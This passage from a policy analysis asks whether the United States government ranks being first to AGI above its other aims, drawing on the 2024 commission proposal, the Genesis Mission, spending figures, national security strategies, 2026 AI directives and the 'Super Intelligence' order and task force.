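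The programme also had no clear test of success. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched a competent professional in every domain would meet the first criterion but not the second. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because a detonation would clearly show that the bomb worked.

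### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The evidence for this should be in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which discusses Chinese AI at length. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 it announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. By one estimate, the Chinese state had directed more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and a new fund had just raised another $47.5 billion. Together, these sums come to about $20 billion a year over ten years, for chips of every kind.

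All of this supports the weaker claim that China wants to lead in AI, and none of it is about AGI. The USCC's own comparison also gave little cause for alarm. It put the United States ahead in models, total computing power and advanced chips, and Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. As far as Ball could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation itself, out of roughly 800 pages. He concluded that someone had inserted the proposal late to test the reaction.

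Critics also found factual errors. The USCC wrote that "ChatGPT-3" had surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but no such product existed, and ChatGPT ran at first on a model called GPT-3.5. The commission also described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge had checked the text, which is worrying in a document that proposes a national crash programme. But they have little bearing on whether the commission is right about China's intentions, so they damage its case much less than the missing evidence does.

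The closest thing to a reply came in February 2025, when two commissioners spoke to Axios for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said he had put the idea to his colleagues, which fits Ball's guess that the proposal began with a few people. He had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than expected. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

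This is an argument from precaution. It has some force, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that surprised many Americans, and because waiting for proof could leave the United States at a lasting disadvantage if the first to arrive keeps its lead. But the same argument would justify a crash programme in any technology that a rival might be developing in secret. A year later the commission applied it to quantum computing. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and presumes that China is racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and is probably hiding its most advanced work.

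The commission may have had better evidence than it published, since it received classified briefings in 2024 and put some of what it learned into a secret annex. But Kuiken's defence of the proposal makes it less likely that a secret finding prompted it, because he relied on what the agencies might miss rather than on anything they had found.

### What became of the proposal

When the commissioners spoke to Axios, Congress was busy with its budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. There is no public sign that Congress has created or funded such an AGI programme. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 does require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study, among other things, where AGI might lead. This is far short of a race, but it is a sensible first step for a government that is unsure whether a leap is coming.

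The DX priority rating would have been easier to arrange than the funding, because a defence secretary can assign it without a new law. The commission wanted Congress to direct the secretary to assign it. No DX rating for AI as a whole has become public.

The White House preferred to endorse private plans. In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump to announce Stargate, which was to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Trump promised help with the power supply, and investors were to provide the capital. Helberg had suggested something similar on the day the report came out. According to ThePrint, he cited faster permits for data centres as an example of how a public-private partnership could speed up AI. Faster permits cost the Treasury almost nothing and let the companies decide what to build.

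The commission's emphasis also shifted. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led its account of the next annual report with the quantum initiative. The public recommendations on technology that year also covered biotechnology, manufacturing and the enforcement of chip controls. Another recommendation, on advanced technology competition, is in a classified annex and could include the AGI programme. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper published in March, still described a contest over AI that would shape the balance of power for decades, but its account of the Chinese side focused on open models and cheap deployment in factories, logistics and robotics. AI remained prominent in the annual report of November 2026, which has 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) named AI, chips and data security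 in its headline, and the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the "AI tech stack" along with undersea competition, commodities and Taiwan.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, about a year after the commission's proposal, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*. It opens by stating that America is in a race for global technology dominance in AI, and calls for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Going by those two phrases alone, Trump had adopted the commission's idea.

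The work he ordered is different. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, must combine its supercomputers and the government's large scientific datasets in one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade.

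The commission's plan was to build AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission uses AI to produce other things, such as alloys, reactors and drugs. Its success doesn't depend on what China has achieved by a given date, so a Chinese laboratory building a better general model first wouldn't make it fail. In terms of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, the mission has no goal state at which one side wins and the other loses.

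The funding was also modest. Trump's executive order set no budget, but a president cannot appropriate funds that way. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million for the mission. By Levin and Maas's figures, the Large Hadron Collider cost more than that in each year of its construction.

The mission arguably still matters to a race for frontier AI. Agents that automate research could automate AI research too, and better chips are on the order's list of fields. The national laboratories also have secure sites and staff used to secrecy, so a later president who wanted a crash programme could start it there. The order does not start such a programme, but it makes one somewhat easier to start.

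### Setting the sums side by side

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of GDP a year at their peak, which Levin and Maas use as their benchmark for a sprint. In today's American economy of roughly $32 trillion, that share is $128 billion a year. Three years at that rate would cost $384 billion, which is consistent with Ball's guess of hundreds of billions over the next few years.

The Council on Foreign Relations puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, most of it for drones and other vehicles. In the private sector, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 as of their first-quarter results, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit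 $725 billion in 2026*).

| Spending | Billion dollars | Share of a GDP of $32 trillion | Compared with the Apollo peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to 2026 | 128 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Planned capital spending of four firms, 2026 | 725 | 2.3% | 566% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | 13.4 | 0.04% | 10% |
| Federal AI research outside defence, fiscal 2025 | 3.3 | 0.01% | 2.6% |
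| Genesis Mission investments announced in December 2025 | 0.32 | 0.001% | 0.25% |

Even if all drone spending is counted as part of a race to AGI, the two federal budget lines total $16.7 billion, about an eighth of what Apollo would cost today. The research figure alone is about one thirty-ninth of that cost. Secret programmes could add to these sums, but filling the gap would take more than $110 billion a year, over a tenth of a defence budget of about $1 trillion. That much spending would be hard to hide from the congressional committees that approve the money, or from the firms that would supply the chips.

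A small budget is weaker evidence of low priority in a program's first years than it is later. NASA's spending grew about eightfold between 1961, when Kennedy announced the moon landing, and 1966. The same growth would raise federal AI research spending from $3.3 billion to about $26 billion, only a fifth of the benchmark. To match Apollo from this starting point, the government would have to increase spending much faster than it did for NASA, and the increase would appear in the president's budget requests.

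The private total needs just as much caution, because it also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Nobody outside the firms knows what share goes into developing more capable AI. Matching Apollo would take about 18% of the total, or $128 billion out of $725 billion. If the four firms put more than that share of their capital spending into frontier development, American companies are already paying for an effort on Apollo's scale, even without counting what OpenAI, Anthropic and others raise for themselves.

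### Whether private money replaces public money

Investors are already spending several times what Apollo cost, so another $10 billion from Congress would hardly change who reaches AGI first. A government that badly wanted to win might instead focus on things money can't buy quickly, such as permits, grid connections and protection against spies. Helberg's remark about permits is consistent with this, and so is Stargate.

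Kuiken also pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had worked through contracts with industry, and he expected the AGI programme to do the same. Industry did do the work in both projects, but the state chose the goal, was the only customer and owned the result. No company would have built a moon rocket for the market in 1965, so Apollo shrank when Congress cut NASA's money. AI companies, by contrast, have many millions of paying customers and would keep building data centres if the federal government lost interest.

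Large private investment is therefore poor evidence of what the government wants. It would look much the same whether the government was set on being first, only wanted a thriving industry, or had no AI policy at all. Investors fund frontier models because they expect profits, and they can change course if the profits disappoint. A firm may decide that a cheaper model for office work is more profitable than a more capable one, or that a foreign customer is worth more than a domestic one. A government whose main priority was being first would have to be ready to overrule such decisions.

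Among other practical questions, Ball asked who would choose between the companies' different technical approaches, whether the government would merge the leading laboratories, and whether it would let their many foreign employees stay. He also noted that in 2024 the government had open antitrust investigations into Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and was trying to break up Google, which he described as the world's largest owner of computing power. An administration that put the AI lead above everything would be unlikely to break up its strongest contender, though Trump had said he didn't want to break up Google.

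Ball doubted that state control would help. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months if it chose to, and could then put all its chips in one place. If both countries turned AI into a state project, the United States might lose the advantage it gets from its companies. On this view, even a government determined to be first could sensibly leave its firms alone. Some of Ball's other doubts now look mistaken, especially his expectation that the next generation of large models would disappoint.

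The low public spending is therefore only moderate evidence against the claim. It rules out a state crash programme like the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but not a government that is content to let its firms race and clears the way for them. Such a government would differ from one that merely likes having a strong industry in how it acts when the firms' interests conflict with keeping the lead. The DX rating was designed for this situation, since it would let officials take the firms' chips for the state's purposes. At least until the October 2026 task force was created, officials had shown no public wish to use it that way.

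### A race that people talk about

Some scholars think the race the commission wanted to win existed mostly in rhetoric. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk and governance, argues in the book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the evidence on China's actual policy does not support the American story of a race to a decisive lead. He sees a danger that officials who act on this story will create the race it describes.

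Some of those who promote this story also stand to gain from it. ThePrint noted that in the week before the commission published its report, OpenAI had released a proposed blueprint for American AI strategy and called for more government funding. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him alongside Trump, who proclaimed in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such interests do not make the story false, but they do make the number of people who repeat it a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

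Critics of the commission compared its warning with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American defence officials and politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, or soon would. John F. Kennedy used the claim in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles in place when the United States had dozens. The United States went ahead with a large build-up anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more of these missiles than the United States. The imaginary gap contributed to the Soviet build-up, as did the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

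The 1960 dispute over missiles resembles 2024 fairly closely in one respect, because the commission also called for a crash effort even though its own findings put the United States ahead. The AI case is worse in other respects. Both superpowers were building missiles in 1960 and the dispute was over how many, whereas it is unclear whether the other side has entered a race to AGI at all. Satellites could also settle the missile dispute within a couple of years. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted in this way, because nobody can measure its capabilities precisely. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI programme could therefore last much longer.

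The reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that false beliefs about a race can make a real one, after which it no longer matters who was right at the start. A small example shows how, with invented numbers and two governments that would both prefer peace. Each gets 3 points if neither races. A government that races alone gets 2, since it risks accidents and spoils its relations with the other. If both race, each gets 1, and a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that a government assigns to its rival's racing. Its expected scores are:

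- if it races: 2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 2 − *p*
- if it holds back: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 3 − 3*p*

Racing scores higher once *p*, the probability a government assigns to its rival racing, is above one half. At 30%, holding back scores 2.1 points and racing scores 1.7. If a report or a speech raises the estimate to 60%, racing scores 1.4 and holding back scores 1.2. The rival sees this and raises its own estimate. Both then race, even if neither wants dominance, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back.

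Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept all of this, since it is what he fears. It means that governments' priorities could change quickly, and that official talk of a race has effects even without funding. But rivals discount talk, and an advisory commission that Congress ignores is easier to discount than a $128 billion budget. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this is not a second independent opinion. If they are right, though, China had still not joined the race nearly two years after the commission called for one.

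## Where American security documents rank AI

The commission could only advise, but presidents and cabinet secretaries can direct agencies through the documents they sign. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the Trump administration issued seven documents that bear on the AI race. Four are about AI alone: an executive order of January 2025, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and an order and a memorandum of June 2026. The other three, the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, cover foreign policy, defence and threats in general. These three matter most for the claim that AI comes first, because an order about AI will describe AI as vital whether or not the government ranks it above other priorities.

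### Dominance without a finish line

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025). This does not look like the start of a race to a leap, because a country can only sustain a position it already has, and Trump set no target that would end the contest once somebody reached it. He told officials to cancel Biden-era rules that conflicted with this policy and to write an action plan within 180 days, but he provided no money and started no research.

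The legal definition of "AI" makes the aim even broader. Trump used the definition in an existing statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. A bank's fraud filter therefore counts as AI, as does a frontier model.

The action plan, published in July 2025 as "Winning the Race", states that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association), quotes this sentence and describes the race as primarily with China. The plan's goals also include innovating faster than competitors and removing regulations that hold companies back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a government in a race to treat safety rules this way, although an administration that dislikes regulation in general might have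 removed them anyway.

America's AI Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It does not specify an end point for AI development or mention AGI.

### Borders, the hemisphere and trade

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, released on 4 December 2025 according to the legal site Lawfare, is the administration's fullest statement of what it wants abroad. Its first priority is ending mass migration, and the White House wrote that "Border security is the primary element of national security". The other priorities are civil liberties, making allies pay more for their own defence, peace deals, and economic security. AI comes up only once among them, as one of the technologies that cheap energy would help. The White House named AI five times in the 29 pages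 and never mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

A different list in the same document gives the claim more support. It sets out five "core, vital national interests" that the country must focus on above all others: a stable Western Hemisphere free of hostile powers, an end to foreign damage to the American economy together with open sea lanes in the Indo-Pacific, the freedom of Europe, a Middle East that no adversary dominates, and American leadership in technology. The list leaves out many subjects, so including technology suggests that it is a high priority. But technology comes last, and AI shares its place with biotechnology and quantum computing. The White House also described the interest as making sure that American technology and standards "drive the world forward", which means it wants other countries to use them.

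Two passages come closer to showing how the White House would choose if AI conflicted with another priority. One is about Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The White House mentioned the factories but wrote that Taiwan matters "mostly because" of its location, which gives access to a second chain of Pacific islands and divides Northeast from Southeast Asia. A government that cared above all about being first to a leap in AI capability would probably value the island mainly for its factories.

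In the strategy, the White House also refused to open the labour market in the search for "global talent" if this undercut American workers. American AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. The refusal covered the whole labour market, and the White House could still make exceptions for a few hundred AI researchers. Even so, it put control of migration ahead of recruiting foreign talent that a frontier race would need.

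The White House also rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The drafters may have had occupations and distant wars in mind rather than AI. But they also promised to prevent other countries from dominating the world, and a government can race for that reason if it thinks a rival would otherwise gain that advantage first.

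The Pentagon published its own strategy on 23 January 2026. In the memorandum that introduces the *2026 National Defense Strategy*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed four aims: defend the homeland and American interests in the Western Hemisphere, deter China "through strength, not confrontation", get allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuild the defence industry. Army Times (2026) reported that the first aim had replaced the long-standing goal of countering China as the military's top priority. In *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), the Polish research institute OSW also interprets the strategy as putting that aim first, with the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific second.

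The 2026 National Defense Strategy mentions AI once in its 34 pages, in a sentence that commits the Pentagon to using advances such as AI to increase arms production. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS described this use as "for factories, not warfighting" in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). The 2022 strategy referred to technology more than 70 times and the 2018 strategy more than 20 times. For comparison, CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* counts 47 references to the president in the new document and finds extensive discussion of drugs and migration.

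Word counts are a crude measure of priorities. The 2022 strategy mentioned technology often but didn't commit anyone to a race for AGI, and the Pentagon has continued to pursue AI since January. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. But Pettyjohn points out that the Pentagon's strategy is supposed to set the priorities that then drive investment in technology. If being first to a leap in AI had been the Pentagon's main aim, its leaders would have had good reason to say so in the strategy.

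### The intelligence agencies on being first

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its Annual Threat Assessment in March. The assessment's main concerns for the homeland were organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. The next chapter covers AI and quantum computing, ahead of the chapter on military, space, cyber and nuclear threats. Defense One (2026) headlined its coverage *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*.

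The agencies explained that they put threats to the homeland first and then arranged the rest by type and region, so the order of the chapters is weak evidence of how important they consider AI. A list of threats also doesn't show what a government wants to achieve, since officials can rank a danger highly without wanting to be the first to create it.

The chapter does contain the clearest official statement on the value of being ahead. The agencies wrote that a leading role in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that China aims to take over as global leader by 2030. However, they expected AI's influence to grow across all industries over the coming years. The uses they described were choosing targets, designing weapons and sorting through large datasets. They wrote that China was spreading AI at scale at home and abroad, and they did not discuss AGI in this chapter.

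The agencies do have a threshold in mind for quantum computing. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects banking, medical and government data, and no country has built one yet. The agencies wrote that countries that develop quantum computers early would gain "an extraordinary technological advantage". They used no such language about AI, perhaps because they saw no comparable threshold there, or because they disagreed about one and left it out. The assessment also deals mainly with the coming year, so it might have left out a leap that analysts expected in 2028.

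Gabbard presented the findings to the Senate on 18 March as director of national intelligence (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). She discussed competition with China over AI after cartels, terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and the Arctic. Three of her roughly fifty paragraphs were about AI, including one about hackers. Her strongest words on AI were about keeping humans in control of the machines, which is a reason for caution rather than speed.

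### The two directives of June 2026

By summer the government had been forced to respond to a real jump in one capability. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in computer code, which meant that it could also help people break into computer systems. In response, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He again referred to "dominance", but as something that better cybersecurity would strengthen, and nearly all the tasks he set were defensive.

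Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that operators of important systems can repair weaknesses early. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump stated that nothing in this section of the order authorised a compulsory licence for new models.

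Officials thus set a threshold for AI capability, but they defined it by the harm a model could do to computer networks. Crossing it carries no reward and gives the state no lasting lead. The order also came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse it must form to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Klare sees the order as part of a shift toward greater caution. However, it is weak evidence against a race, because a voluntary check of at most 30 days delays a developer only briefly and gives the government an early look at the best models.

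Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Of the phrases in the seven documents, this is the closest to a decisive strategic advantage, because the lead it describes is both large and lasting.

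The memorandum's instructions are about using AI. Its four pillars are adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial systems, making sure they are reliable and controllable, and keeping commanders accountable for them. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to soldiers and spies. The government was worried about being behind the public, but a government with its own secret frontier programme would be ahead, at least inside that programme.

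Three other instructions fit a state that is preparing for a race:

- Intelligence agencies must give priority to collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness.
- Security agencies must offer willing companies help with vetting staff, protecting data centres and stopping rivals from copying their models through distillation.
- Officials must plan high-security computing facilities for the next generation of AI systems, if Congress provides the money.

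A government waiting for a clear path to the leap would want all of these, but so would one that feared spies and hackers. Help that firms can decline is also far from state control. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain more ambitious plans, although nothing in the public text suggests this.

### Three aims under one word

"Dominance" covers three aims in these documents, and only one of them could amount to a frontier race. The first is to lead in frontier models. The January 2025 order serves this aim. In its fact sheet for the June memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House also boasts that private investment ensures that "the frontier of this technology is built here at home". That claim is about where companies build the best models, and would still be true if a Chinese company reached a particular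 threshold a few months before an American one.

The second aim is to sell American chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. The passages on AI in the National Security Strategy are mainly about this aim, and in them the White House praised Trump for winning the Gulf states' support for "America's superior AI technology". The third aim is to use AI in the armed forces, which is the main purpose of the June memorandum. The fact sheet lists the action plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, so it presents the first two aims together.

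| Document | First priority | Where AI stands | AGI or a sudden leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2025 | Global AI dominance | Only subject | Neither |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning a race for AI dominance | Only subject | A race without a defined end; no AGI |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | Border security | Last of five core interests, with biotechnology and quantum computing | Neither |
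| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Homeland and Western Hemisphere | One mention, for arms factories | Neither |
| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Threats to the homeland | Second chapter, with quantum computing | "First-mover advantage"; no AGI in that chapter |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber defence | Main subject | A threshold for hacking ability; no AGI |
| Memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Military and intelligence use of AI | Only subject | "Decisive and enduring" advantage; no AGI |

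These aims can conflict. Exporting scarce chips may leave fewer for American laboratories. An army needs reliable systems, so a well-tested older model may serve it better than the newest one.

One such conflict happened in February 2026. Anthropic, one of the few companies at the frontier, insisted in contract talks that the Pentagon should not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to Klare, this essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude and the dispute went to court. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

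The Pentagon's reported dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of a wish for military control than of how highly the government ranks the frontier lead, since it concerned how the Pentagon could use existing models, not how fast Anthropic should develop new ones. A government that ranked the lead above everything would hesitate to treat one of its strongest contenders this way, but one that expected a decisive leap might pick the same fight to make sure no company could overrule it.

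### What a ranking on paper is worth

Someone who believes the claim can still make a reasonable case from these documents. Trump put dominance at the head of his first AI order, and in June 2026 he promised a decisive advantage. In the National Security Strategy, the White House called economic and technological preeminence the surest long-term way to prevent a large war. Borders may therefore be the most urgent concern even if technology is the most important. Private firms build the models, so there is little about them to put in a defence strategy. All three of the broader documents also came out by March 2026, before officials had drawn their conclusions from Mythos and before the order of 29 September 2026 on "Super Intelligence".

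Secrecy is a less convincing explanation here, because a government that wanted to hide its interest in a leap would have little reason to announce a race for global dominance on the White House website. Trump and his officials made large public claims about AI, but when they compared it with other aims, they put borders and the Western Hemisphere first and gave trade and industry far more space.

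Gabbard told the Senate that the threat assessment followed the priorities of the National Security Strategy, and OSW describes the defence strategy as reaffirming the security strategy. The three documents therefore reflect a single White House judgement, so their agreement on AI's rank adds little evidence.

Within months, that judgement proved right about the Western Hemisphere, where American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but wrong about the Middle East. The White House had written that the region no longer dominated American foreign policy, yet on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. A published strategy is clearly an unreliable guide to what a president will do next, but in this case the strategy gave too little weight to the Middle East, and nothing suggests that the war there was fought over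 AI.

### AGI in Congress

In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress ordered a study of AGI and required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to carry it out. The committee must examine how AI might develop toward AGI, assess how far rivals have come, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems, including ways for people to override them. Its report is due in early 2027. These tasks suggest that Congress had not settled the first of the claim's four parts, let alone decided to be first.

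Some members of Congress have made up their minds about the importance of leading in AI. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, on 25 June 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider whose bite gave Spider-Man his powers, and said that it could create a superhero or a supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). The comparison comes close to saying that AI would transform whoever held it. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told the same audience that the country must not lose the race to its "biggest adversary", and called it a moral race as well as an economic and military one. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead.

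Bessent, Mast and Banks were all comparing outcomes within AI. Bessent did not say that Chinese leadership in AI was a bigger risk than war or a financial crisis, and in Quaggin's account neither Mast nor Banks said what the country should give up to win. The two lawmakers were at an event on export controls, so the policy under discussion was slowing China down rather than funding faster American development.

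Other members of Congress want to slow American companies too. One House bill would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, a step that Trump's June order left voluntary. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence goes much further.

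## The American "Super Intelligence" order and task force

The White House did not mention superintelligence in its National Security Strategy of December 2025. On 29 September 2026, hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Judged only by their names, the order and the task force openly commit Washington to a leap in AI capability, which its earlier documents did not do.

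### A new name with an old meaning

The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows that the order gives the new term the legal definition Congress had written for artificial intelligence. Trump had used the same definition in January 2025, and it is broad enough that "Super Intelligence" now includes software such as a bank's fraud filter.

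Trump justified the new name by pointing to current AI systems, which he wrote "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and, as they improve, represent a new era. This suggests that he thinks AI is transformative, or wants people to believe he does. But he did not claim that machines had surpassed people, or tell anyone to build machines that would.

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) both point out that the term already had another meaning. Before the order, an official who wanted America to lead the world in superintelligence probably meant a leap in AI capability, but an official who says the same thing now may mean selling more chatbots.

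A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October shows that the official meaning of "super intelligence" (SI) includes ordinary AI. In the memorandum, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department promises protection against "the misuse of SI" by foreign states, international criminal gangs and people engaged in fraud, and fraudsters use ordinary AI. Readers could also miss a real change of policy, because an official who did mean machines beyond human ability would have no separate official term for them. They now have to look for other clues, such as whether the official names a threshold or explains what a rival would gain by crossing it.

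Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition that reflected the capabilities of frontier systems and to advise whether it should replace the old one. A definition tied to a level of capability might show what the government thinks it is racing toward, but no draft had become public by early December. The adviser only had to submit one to the president and may have done so on time.

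On the day the deadline expired, Trump attacked a Fox News host for saying "artificial" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. In October he had called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal procedure with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

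Both newspapers attribute the new name to AI's unpopularity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government might rename an unpopular technology whether or not it wanted to win a frontier race, so the order is very weak evidence for the claim.

### Who runs the force and what it can do

Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in the summer of 2026, chairs the task force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists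 the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries on the task force.

According to press reports summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. The force must also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Its report to Trump must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

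The task force has 120 days for this work. That period would end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. But Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. That puts the deadline at about 12 February.

The members divided up the work at that meeting. The table is based on Clayton's account in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

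| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Risk study | David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser |
| Early warnings from laboratories about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| Carrying out the accord with AI companies | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |

The task force has no publicly known budget or powers of its own. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the force depends on powers that its members' agencies and other departments already hold. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The advisory commission's 2024 AGI programme would have included multiyear contracts and priority access to scarce chips. Nobody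 has reported anything similar for the task force.

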